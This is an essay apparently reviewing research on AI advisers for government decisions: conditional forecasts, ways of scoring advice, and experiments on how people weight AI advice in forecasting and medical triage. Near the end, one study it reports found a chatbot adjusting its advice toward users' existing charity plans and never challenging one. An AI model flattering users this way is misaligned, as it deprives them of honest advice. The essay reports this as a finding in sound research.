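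Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed governing by such markets, agrees that the prices were biased. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says the bias arises when people set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. His remedy is to announce the decision's timing just before it is made and let people who know what the decider knows take part. Dynomight doubts that this is enough, and has a proof that no adjustment to the payouts will make people bet their true beliefs as long as low prices cancel the bets.

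The order of events also affects an AI adviser's forecast, even though the adviser isn't betting. Suppose the minister plans to run a pilot and go ahead only if it succeeds. The chance that the charge works "if it goes ahead" is then high, even if the charge is a doubtful idea today, because going ahead implies a good pilot. Hanson's remedy is close to two of FutureSearch's conditions, that the decision comes soon and that the decider shares the context. The remedy should be easier to follow in a private briefing than in a public market, because the adviser can ask the minister about motives that traders would have to guess.

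### Ways to check an adviser

The cleanest test is to choose at random. If a coin toss decides whether the toy model's law passes, its passing is no longer evidence about shocks, and both forecasts become 8.5%. Dynomight describes a more practical version that randomizes only a few decisions. Before each decision, the decider rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the decider does whatever seems best, and the forecasts are not scored. On a 20, a coin toss picks between the two options, and the forecast for the chosen option is scored. Only about one decision in 40 would go against the decider's judgment, because the coin would agree with the decider half the time.

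This approach suits a department that makes hundreds of small decisions. If 40 towns want free buses and there is money for only 20, a lottery is already a fair way to choose, and it lets the government score forecasts for both the towns that get free buses and the towns that don't. The approach won't work for one-off national choices.

Forecasting the results of randomised trials before they are published requires no new randomisation. In the virus trial, human experts made such forecasts and badly overestimated how much AI models would help novices. An ordinary conditional forecast couldn't have exposed that error, because only a trial compares novices who have the models with novices who don't. Researchers studying how people take advice have also used forecasts of an education experiment. For AI advisers, the results need to be unpublished so that the model can't have had access to them.

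Dynomight would go further and have people bet on the results of a hundred expensive trials, run a random 5% of them to settle the bets, and use the forecasts to choose which others to fund. Nobody has tested this idea. Trials also tend to cover things like tutoring and medicines, and an adviser who predicts those well may still be poor at predicting what a pause in AI training would do. Still, judging advisers by how well they predict trials looks like the best test for a government choosing between them now, because the trials are happening anyway and no minister has to let chance settle a decision.

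Neither method helps much when the outcome is decades away. Conditional trees break a long-term question into questions about earlier events that people can check. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asked which events would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 questions, such as whether an AI system will freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year by 2030. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would shift their forecast of extinction by 2100.

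A sign scores well if it would change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. That figure rests on eight people's guesses about how their own views would change, and the method took more than 20 interviews. A much smaller tree would be enough for the congestion charge. The minister could ask what the first year's bus passenger numbers, or the number of exemptions granted, would imply about traffic in ten years.

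A tree can't separate causes from signs. The measure of a good question captures how closely two events are related, and Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, notes that it deliberately leaves out any other causal information. In the toy model, learning whether the law passed would change the forecast of disaster by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and learning whether there was a shock would change it by 6.7. The useless law is a real warning sign, so it would belong in the tree, but a minister could easily mistake it for something to avoid.

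### What the minister needs to hear

If a briefing says "If the congestion charge goes ahead, there's a 60% chance that traffic will be worse in two years", the minister could wrongly conclude that the charge makes traffic worse. It would be much safer to say that traffic will probably get worse anyway, but that bringing in the charge this month would cut the chance from 75% to 60%, mainly because some commuters would take the train. The minister then knows what the decision would change and why. If the adviser knows only that cities with charges tend to have bad traffic, and can't tell how much of it the charges caused, the minister needs to know that too.

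The adviser should also make clear whose reactions the forecast includes. A forecast that traffic will fall if the mayor doesn't exempt residents is different from one that already accounts for a possible exemption. FutureSearch makes the same point about donations. An anonymous gift and a public one can have different effects, so there is no single correct answer to what the money would do.

A minister who isn't sure which kind of number they have been given can ask what the forecasts would be if a secret coin toss had determined the decision. For the AI pause, asking this would have removed the shock from the comparison. Opus 5 explained the shock in its answer, but someone shortening it for a policymaker could easily keep the 62% and the 8% and drop the explanation.

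## How much accuracy people gain from advice

A clear and accurate briefing is useful only if it improves the minister's own forecast. The few experiments that have compared people's forecasts with and without advice differ too much for an average of their results to be meaningful.

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers for the end of December. The questions covered an index of transport shares, migrants reaching Europe by sea, the computing power of the Bitcoin network, commercial flights, new AI papers and the price of a dollar in roubles. This early study, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), used AI models that are now very old.

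All participants had a chatbot and could use it as much or as little as they liked. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model, instructed not to forecast.

The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth, then divided by the spread of the control group's errors so that errors in forecasting flights and roubles could be compared. The average error was 0.89 in the control group. The good assistant cut it by 24%, to 0.68, and the one that gave deliberately bad advice cut it by 28%, to 0.64.

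### How bad advice can help

Part of this odd result comes from the Bitcoin question. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, a far smaller number. People with the bad assistant were less likely to make this mistake, and their median forecast was about 100,000 times higher. The good assistant's forecast was only 49% too low when the researchers asked it directly, so people whose forecasts were off by orders of magnitude can't have been copying it.

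Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question after seeing the data, so these figures are weaker evidence than the original ones, though probably closer to the assistants' true effects.

The bad assistant still helped, even though its own forecasts were very inaccurate. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of AI papers by 322%. The researchers suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many people had no idea of the right order of magnitude. If you don't know whether the world has five thousand flights a day or five million, almost any informed number helps. On the flights question, the bad assistant was 46% too high, yet the people using it had an average error of just 0.03, because the control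 group's guesses were so wild that a 46% error is tiny on the scale used.

The minister probably knows roughly how many cars enter the capital, and so has less to gain from this kind of advice than someone guessing the number of flights.

Bad advice also did harm that doesn't appear in the individual scores. A group's median forecast loses much of its advantage if everyone errs in the same direction. Leaving out Bitcoin, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant's own forecasts were too high on every question, so it probably pushed its users' forecasts upward. If ministers all consult the same bad adviser, each could improve a little while the cabinet's collective judgment gets worse.

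For the same reason, agreement after a briefing is weak evidence of accuracy. When Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results of the virus trial and one another's forecasts, the group's estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak converged, but nobody knows yet whether the estimates became more accurate.

The 2023 experiment can't show what share of the gap the advice closed, because no experts answered the questions and the researchers didn't score the AI alone on the same scale. It also had no group without a chatbot, so Schoenegger and colleagues admit that their assistants might have made people less accurate than they would have been alone, though they doubt it. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, and Ming's Berkeley pilot, with 14 teams using AI and 12 without, is too small to substitute for a repeat.

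### A one-line briefing

A German experiment comes closer to testing a briefing, though it did not involve AI. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 other people to predict the results of a survey about schools.

In that survey, 3,133 people said whether the government should spend more on schools. Beforehand, the researchers told one group nothing, told another that the country already spent €7,300 a year on each pupil, and offered a third a link to that figure. Support for more spending was 77% among people told nothing, 59% among those told the figure and 72% among those offered the link. Fewer than a quarter of those offered the link opened it.

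The forecasters knew the design but not the results. About 1,000 of the non-experts also learned that, in a similar survey the year before, 78% of people who hadn't seen the spending figure wanted more spending. That percentage was almost exactly the right answer for the first group. Psychologists call a number like this an anchor, because people's estimates tend to stay near it.

The table gives the average forecasts. The last column is calculated from them, using the distance between each average and the actual result.

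| Survey group | Actual support | Non-experts | Non-experts with the anchor | Experts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nothing | 77% | 47% | 53% | 65% | 0.33 |
| Told the spending figure | 59% | 41% | 46% | 49% | 0.63 |
| Offered a link | 72% | 40% | 45% | 53% | 0.38 |

Adding up the errors across the three groups, the one-line briefing closed about 40% of the gap between non-experts and professors.

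The advice could have improved accuracy far more. Anyone who repeated "78%" for the first group would have been off by one point, while the professors' average was off by 12. The share of the gap closed would then have been about 1.6. But the average forecast moved only 6 of the 31 points from 47% to 78%, a weight on advice of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

People missed most of the accuracy they could have gained from the number, though they had some reason not to rely on it fully. It was a year old, the pandemic had begun in the meantime, and nobody had told them how much such surveys change from year to year.

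Grewenig and colleagues also compared the anchor with other factors associated with better forecasts. The anchor cut a typical non-expert's error by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 30. People with the Abitur, the German university-entrance qualification that the researchers call tertiary education, had errors 3 to 4 points smaller than people without it. Errors were about 5 points smaller among people who said they had reasoned from knowledge than among those who said they had gone with their gut. Offering a euro for an accurate answer reduced the error by only about 1 point.

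So on this task, one sentence improved accuracy about as much as several years of school. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could randomly assign the anchor but not schooling, and people who stay in school longer differ in other ways.

Non-experts who said they had searched online or knew of related studies made less accurate forecasts than other non-experts. They may have found the wrong information or misread useful information. If the adviser chooses the right number, a briefing that gives only that number saves the listener from having to find and interpret the evidence.

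### Better on the level, no better on the effect

The anchor helped much less with forecasts of how the information would change people's opinions. Telling people the spending figure lowered support by 18 points. Non-experts expected a drop of 6 points without the anchor and 7 with it, which closed only a tenth of the gap between their forecast and the professors' forecast of 16.

The non-experts raised all three of their forecasts by about the same amount. That's not surprising, because the extra fact was about how popular school spending was, not how people would react to learning its cost. A transport briefing could easily go wrong in this way. If the adviser reports current traffic accurately, the minister's forecast of next year's traffic will improve, but the minister's estimate of the charge's effect may not change.

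The professors were less accurate than the non-experts about the effect of offering people a link. It lowered support by 5 points, while the non-experts expected a drop of 7 and the professors expected 12. But the professors correctly predicted that a link would have less effect than telling people outright, whereas the non-experts expected it to have slightly more.

### What the experts know

Much of the experts' advantage in predicting experiments may come from knowing roughly how large the results will be. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to forecast how hard online workers would work at a simple task under 15 kinds of motivation, such as payment or comparison with other workers. The academics first saw the results of three other versions of the task, which served as a short briefing. Undergraduates, MBA students and online workers also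 made forecasts.

When the researchers scored the size of the errors, the undergraduates did somewhat worse than the academics, the MBA students clearly worse and the online workers much worse. But when they scored only how people ranked the 15 motivations, the differences disappeared. In every group, a typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. The online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95, higher than the academics' 0.83.

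If the minister only needs to know whether the charge or the free buses would cut traffic more, experts may have little advantage for a briefing to pass on. Their advantage matters more when the minister has to decide whether the charge would cut traffic enough to justify angering drivers. This is a guess, because the versions of the task differed by about a paragraph of instructions, and two transport policies differ in far more ways than that.

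Credentials were a poor guide to who would forecast well. DellaVigna and Pope found that full professors were, if anything, less accurate than junior ones, and PhD students were at least as accurate as either. Academics who had written about a particular kind of motivation predicted its effect no better than those who hadn't. The academics had wrongly expected the most-cited among them to do best. In the German experiment, specialists in the economics of education also did no better than other economists.

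*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports similar findings from a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts, gathered by 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field didn't help. Forecasters tended to overestimate effects, as the experts did in the virus trial. More confident forecasters were less accurate, although confidence was associated with greater accuracy among non-experts in both smaller studies.

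Averaging forecasts and choosing forecasters by a trial run both worked better than relying on credentials. In the 2016 study, a typical academic's forecasts were out by 8% of the average score, while the average of all the academics' forecasts was out by only 5% and beat 96% of the individuals. Even averaging five academics' forecasts helped a lot. DellaVigna and Pope also used people's effort, confidence and accuracy on a practice forecast to pick out the top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academics by 15%.

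A government could do this with its own staff before deciding who needs a briefing.

### Combining judgments without a briefing

If people put too little weight on good advice, one solution is to use a simple rule to combine the advice with their own judgment. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

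For example, the minister would predict in writing whether a court will block the charge, and only then open the AI's forecast. If the two predictions differed, an official who had seen neither would settle the question.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The rule gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when just one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

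accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

If people are right 65% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the rule is right about 79% of the time (0.52 + 0.08 + 0.18). A majority vote of three such people would be right about 72% of the time. The rule is therefore more accurate than the people but slightly less accurate than the AI.

Rearranging the formula shows when the rule beats the AI as well, which is only when

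*m* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

For people who are right 65% of the time, the rule helps only if the AI's accuracy is below about 78%. Above that, the second person too often overrules the AI when it was right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the rule gives the correct answer only 83% of the time. If people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the range in which the rule helps is even narrower.

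Berger and colleagues tried the rule on six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. In one, with 52 questions and 111 people, the rule was right 10 percentage points more often than a three-person vote. In the other, with 422 questions from ForecastBench and 500 people, the gain was 4.5 points. Overall, the rule needed 28–44% fewer human judgments than a vote, and it beat votes of 15 people.

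The rule did worse than the AI alone in all six sets. It also discards information, because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same "yes". The AI in the ForecastBench data was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and people would probably add even less to a current model. The managers who judged Kickstarter projects couldn't improve on the best model either.

The best argument for it is that a human has approved every answer, which the law or voters may require. But it's an alternative to a briefing, since nobody hears the AI's reasons before making up their mind. The minister gets a more accurate answer without understanding traffic any better.

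The evidence is weaker for markets, another way to combine people and machines. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), 97 researchers traded alongside bots on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The markets ran in April 2023, and the bots were algorithms trained on 402 earlier repeat studies and did not use a language model.

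The score was the average distance between the final price and the outcome, so lower is better, and a price of 50% on everything would score 0.50. Averaged over six academic fields, mixed markets scored 0.45 and bots alone scored 0.47. In the three fields that also had markets without bots, people alone scored 0.44, slightly better than the mixed markets' 0.45. Each field had only five findings, which is too few to conclude much from any of these differences.

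The bots seem to have added so little because they gave almost the same answer for every finding, which can't help anyone tell a good study from a bad one. Their own prices put the chance of success between 61% and 76% for all 30 findings, and 13 of the findings failed.

### The missing experiment

The German experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a short briefing can give people expert-level judgment. It compared non-experts, with and without a briefing, to experts who answered the same questions on a policy subject with a known result. Giving non-experts one good number closed less than half of the gap between them and the experts, and hardly any of it on the effect of a change. But the briefing was a single sentence with no reasons, and no AI was involved.

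AI could now supply a much better briefing for such a test. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models couldn't search the web, and the studies' results came out after the models' training data ended.

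The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to less than one point on an IQ scale. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. Roughly 80% of results fell inside the models' 80% ranges, as expected of well-calibrated forecasts. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were more detailed, so a minister who describes a congestion charge fully may get a better answer than one who only names it.

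Only the model forecast the results in Vivalt's study, so we can't tell how it compares with economists or how people would use its forecasts. Researchers could easily test both using trials whose results are still unpublished. Some non-experts would get the AI's forecast with a few minutes of explanation, some would get the forecast alone, and others would get nothing. Economists would answer the same questions. Participants would then forecast a second set of trials without the AI, to show whether they had learned to judge effects for themselves.

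None of the experiments above did this, and none included ministers or senior officials. People who take online surveys have little at stake and often have no opinion on the question. A minister who has spent a year promising free buses could give even less weight to an estimate that they won't work.

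## Why listeners fail to use good advice

Suppose the minister guesses that a congestion charge has a 30% chance of cutting traffic by a tenth, and an AI adviser puts the chance at 80%. After the briefing, the minister settles on 45%. That is 15 of the 50 points between the two estimates, or a weight on advice of 0.3:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward an adviser's. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and a common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but few of the reasons for the adviser's. The non-experts in the German school survey gave a very relevant percentage a weight of only about 0.2. People may give AI advice somewhat more weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which 69 people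 moved 0.41 of the way toward the forecasts of a personal AI assistant and 0.44 of the way toward those of a human expert. Another calculation, which gives big disagreements more influence, put the weight on the personal assistant at 0.55, with a wide margin of error. When people saw forecasts from two AIs at once, their own first guess still made up about a third of their final forecast.

People who are already confident in their own judgment tend to give an AI's advice less weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people with AI recommendations estimated the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21. Those who were 50 points more confident in their own first estimates, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 0.14 less weight on average. Forecasting studies offer mixed evidence on whether confident people are usually right, so giving the AI less weight may not be justified.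 A minister with firm opinions about traffic could be hard to brief whether or not those opinions are sound.

### What half-listening costs

Moving only 30% of the way to good advice costs less than it seems to. Assume that the adviser is calibrated, so that when it says 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. The minister's three possible forecasts then have these expected Brier scores:

- first estimate, 30%: 0.8 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.41
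- final estimate, 45%: 0.8 × (1 − 0.45)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.45)² ≈ 0.28
- the adviser's estimate, 80%: 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

Lower is better, and the minister has closed 51% of the gap.

The same share comes out whatever the two estimates are. Call the advice *a* and the minister's forecast *f*. If the event really has probability *a*, the expected Brier score of *f* is

*a*(1 − *a*) + (*f* − *a*)²

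The first part is bad luck that even the adviser can't avoid. The second part is the cost of disagreeing with the adviser, and it depends on the square of the distance between them. A minister with weight *w* shrinks that distance to (1 − *w*) of what it was, which shrinks the cost to (1 − *w*)² of what it was. So

share of the gap closed = 1 − (1 − *w*)²

A weight of 0.2 on the advice closes 36% of the gap, 0.5 closes 75% and 0.7 closes 91%, so a listener with a bad estimate gains the most from the first small shifts toward the advice.

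This assumes that the minister knows nothing relevant that the adviser missed, and that everybody moves by the same fraction. If three ministers in ten adopt the advice and the other seven ignore it, their average weight is 0.3 too, but they close only about 30% of the gap. And a better score doesn't always lead to a better decision. If the minister will bring in the charge only when it's more likely than not to work, moving from 30% to 45% doesn't change the decision.

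### Advice that is sometimes wrong

When a calibrated adviser gives events an 80% chance, a fifth of them don't happen, and the formula allows for that. The formula fails when the adviser makes mistakes that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, because shifting toward the advice can then make the listener's estimate less accurate.

Say the minister has to estimate by how many percent various schemes will cut traffic. The minister's first estimates are always 10 points out. The adviser is exactly right nine times in ten and 30 points out the tenth time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the minister's. These are the average squared errors for different ways of listening:

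| What the minister does | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignores the adviser | 100 |
| Always moves 30% of the way | 57 |
| Always moves 53% of the way | 47 |
| Always adopts the advice | 90 |
| Adopts it when it's right, ignores it when it's wrong | 10 |

The best fixed weight to put on the adviser's answer is *U*/(*U* + *V*), where *U* is the minister's average squared error and *V* is the adviser's. Here it is 100/190, or 53%. The cautious minister who moves 30% of the way toward the adviser's answer is therefore being reasonable, and does far better than one who believes everything. But a minister who knew which tenth of the answers to throw away would do much better than one using any fixed weight.

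Even professionals find it hard to tell when to rely on advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered skin-related questions with help from a model. The researchers didn't warn them that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. The help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have. Unlike the minister, who has no training in traffic, they had years of training to check the answers against.

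### Copying, checking and arguing

In Ming's Berkeley pilot, the nine people who argued with the AI scored 3.8 (lower is better), the 24 who mostly copied it scored 10.4, and the nine who used it to check a prior guess scored 31.7.

The copiers each had one of four models, and even the weakest scored 7.1 by itself, so anyone who copied faithfully should have beaten 10.4. The copiers closed 47% of the gap to the models, which, if the models were calibrated, corresponds to a weight on advice of only about 0.27. Perhaps they took the model's answer on some questions and trusted themselves on others, or perhaps their prompts produced worse forecasts than Ming got.

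A score of 31.7 is about what you would get by being 90% sure every time and right 62% of the time. Ming's notes suggest that the people who checked a prior guess used the model to reinforce what they already thought instead of challenging it, which would produce this kind of overconfidence. The margin of error is wide, though, from 20.6 to 42.7.

Ming writes that the people who argued with the model "matched or exceeded" the market. Their average of 3.8, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 4.1, supports "matched" but not "exceeded", because the market's 3.5 is slightly better. Their lead over the average of the four models could also be chance (p = 0.06), and they may already have been good forecasters who like arguing.

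The pilot was also small. The final analysis covers 77 people, after Ming dropped one with an impossible negative score, and each team forecast only ten questions, all live Polymarket contracts that closed between November 2025 and January 2026. Luck should make scores on ten questions vary a lot, yet the average for people without AI has a margin of error of just 0.3 points either way. Ming acknowledges that scores within each group vary little, and is preparing a larger repeat that will try to assign people to styles instead of observing which ones they use. Until that is done, the pilot gives good reason to test whether arguing with an adviser beats copying it, but only weak evidence that it does.

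### A separate skill

Intelligence doesn't seem to make people better at using advice. Among Ming's AI users, scores on two tests of reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. Perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else, predicted accuracy somewhat better (its correlation with error was −0.32).

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found something similar in a much larger dataset of 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used a statistical model of the kind testing companies use to compare candidates who answered different questions. It estimates how hard each problem is, then gives each person one score for solving problems alone and another for solving them with AI. The two scores measured different skills. People who were better at working out what others know got more from the AI but did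 no better alone.

In practice this means guessing what information the AI lacks and supplying it. A minister who asks about free buses might mention that the buses are already full at rush hour, because a model without the city's passenger counts may answer as if there were seats. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the AI's replies were better at moments when a person was doing more of this. That suggests it depends at least partly on what people remember to do, and not just on a fixed trait.

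Riedl and Weidmann's results are more encouraging for non-experts than most in this area. They report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and that Llama-3.1-8B, a small, weak model, raised it by 23. The people who were worst at the problems gained the most. But people can often check the answer to a reasoning problem by following the steps, which a minister can't do with a forecast of next year's traffic.

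The two studies' results differ on one point. In Ming's pilot, perspective-taking was also correlated with accuracy among people who had no AI, and more strongly than among people who had it. Perspective-taking therefore seems more like a general forecasting skill than one specific to using AI.

### Where the advice gets lost

In August 2024, researchers in Oxford began an experiment that can show at what point good advice is lost. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some people were given a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search and their own knowledge.

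When the researchers pasted in the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. On this task, using the models widened the gap between people's performance and what the models achieved alone.

About two-fifths of the loss came before the model had given any advice. In the actual conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, down from 95%, mainly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people got narrow answers after asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

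The rest of the loss came after the model had given the right answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have worked nearly as well. This is the problem of the adviser who is sometimes wrong, but here most of the suggestions were wrong, and people could barely tell which.

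The models were partly at fault. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a user who told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, which are warning signs of meningitis or a bleed on the brain. GPT-4o suggested that the user had a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark room. Another user described the same scenario slightly differently and was correctly told to seek emergency care. The first user had mentioned the important symptoms, so better listening would not have helped.

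The models were much worse at choosing what to do than at identifying what was wrong. By themselves, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. A minister cares more about this kind of question, and the chatbots didn't help people answer it in the experiment. But the models' own advice was also right less often here, so people had less good advice to use.

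The researchers tried replacing the human participants with AI models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their performance on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it. A government therefore can't find out whether its AI briefings work just by testing them on simulated ministers.

### Have newer models fixed it?

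The three chatbots are now very old. The closest thing to a repeat is a larger trial with a more recent setup. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been published. For now, the evidence on newer models comes from studies that test one part of the process at a time.

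The first half of the problem, where people leave things out, has clearly improved. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own. Some users had a normal chat with a Gemini model and chose what to mention. The model interviewed others before listing likely diagnoses. The interviews made the lists about 28% more accurate on average. When doctors read the same conversations and wrote their own lists, the AI's lists were right more often.

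It made no clear difference to the model's accuracy whether it asked a set of standard questions from medical training or chose its own. This is encouraging for briefings, because a transport department could write its own standard questions, such as when the charge would start, who would be exempt and what the minister has already promised. But Breda and colleagues measured whether the AI was right, not what people did afterwards, so their study provides no evidence about the second half of the loss.

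Interviewing is also still difficult for current models. *Hx2Dx* (2026) had models diagnose cases by questioning a simulated patient. The best model got the diagnosis at least partly right in 54.4% of cases, and the worst scored 32.5 points lower. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) objects that most medical tests of models skip this stage, because they give the model a tidy case that a doctor has already put together. Most forecasting contests skip it too, because their questions have been carefully written to have clear answers, unlike the first question a minister will ask.

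The best evidence on how people use advice once they have it is a German trial from March 2024. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people a real patient's description of symptoms and asked whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or treat the problem at home. People then read a finished answer from either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app called Ada and chose again. They had no conversation with either tool, which makes the trial very close to a briefing without time for questions.

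Ada's advice raised people's accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada itself had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%, so people closed about two-thirds of the gap between their unaided accuracy and Ada's. With ChatGPT's advice, accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2%, perhaps because people ignored it or because following it spoiled as many decisions as it corrected. The result for Ada shows that people with no training can get most of the benefit of good advice from reading one page.

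Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people while they used one of the two systems. Some accepted a recommendation because it fit what they already knew. People who judge advice this way are unlikely to discover that they're wrong. Some found the amount of information overwhelming, and some wanted to know how certain the system was.

Listeners who know something about the subject may gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with an AI model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with AI got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. A medical student probably knows which symptoms to pass on and can recognise a good answer even if they couldn't have come up with it. If so, it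 would be better to brief an official who has worked on transport for a few years, and the minister should have that official in the room.

### Advice that people like and don't follow

People can trust an adviser without acting on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers would carry out the winner's choice. Before deciding, some people discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

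People thought the AI was much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about eight times as many words. Yet people who talked to the AI gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a human and £30.40 for those who talked to nobody. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. What people had planned to give before the conversation very strongly predicted what they gave after it.

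This doesn't quite show that people ignored the advice, because the model had already adjusted its advice toward their views. When the researchers gave it the choice directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tests. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also supported 87% of people's plans and never openly challenged one. There is also no correct amount to give to charity, and people may be more willing to change their minds about a factual question, such as whether a charge will cut traffic.

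Longer conversations don't necessarily help. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other about risks to humanity. They exchanged written arguments for months and had a financial incentive to be persuasive, but the two groups barely changed their views. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

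On the questions that have since been settled, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters did about equally well. If two people are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, each should give the other's forecast the same weight as their own, which would have brought the two sides together. Each side may have had a good reason to discount the other, and questions that get settled within a few years may not show who is right about extinction. Still, if people who forecast for a living can spend months on each other's arguments and hardly change their minds, a ten-minute briefing probably won't change a minister's mind on a question where the minister has already taken a side.

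### Can listening be taught?

People can probably learn to listen better to some extent, but studies so far have mostly measured how well they listen, not tried to improve it. Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, criticize this and argue that experiments should give people ways to learn how to work with an AI and test whether they learn.

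The simplest thing to teach listeners is how accurate the adviser is. In the experiment with photographs, people who thought the AI was right 90% of the time gave its advice about 0.10 more weight than people who thought it was right 60% of the time. If showing people the adviser's record had the same effect, it would raise a weight from 0.3 to 0.4 and the share of the gap closed from 51% to 64%. That would be worth adding a slide to the briefing, though it wouldn't help anyone spot the wrong answers.

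Another idea is to make people think by withholding the answer. Ming gave a further 30 people a model that asked questions but didn't share its own forecast. Nine of them (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 people (21%) who had ordinary models, a difference that could easily be chance. The nine who reasoned with the questioning model scored 4.2, almost as good as their counterparts with ordinary models, even though their version was built on the weakest of the four models. But the people who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, no better than people without AI. Nearly everyone hated the questioning model, with satisfaction between 1 and 2 out of 10, so a minister would probably soon stop using it.

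The adviser has to do some of the work of making its advice usable. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) point out that a very capable model may still not express its reasoning in a way people can learn from, and they built a test of this with 118 people. A model that does well on ForecastBench may not do well on a test like theirs, and a government choosing an adviser for briefings needs one that does well on both.

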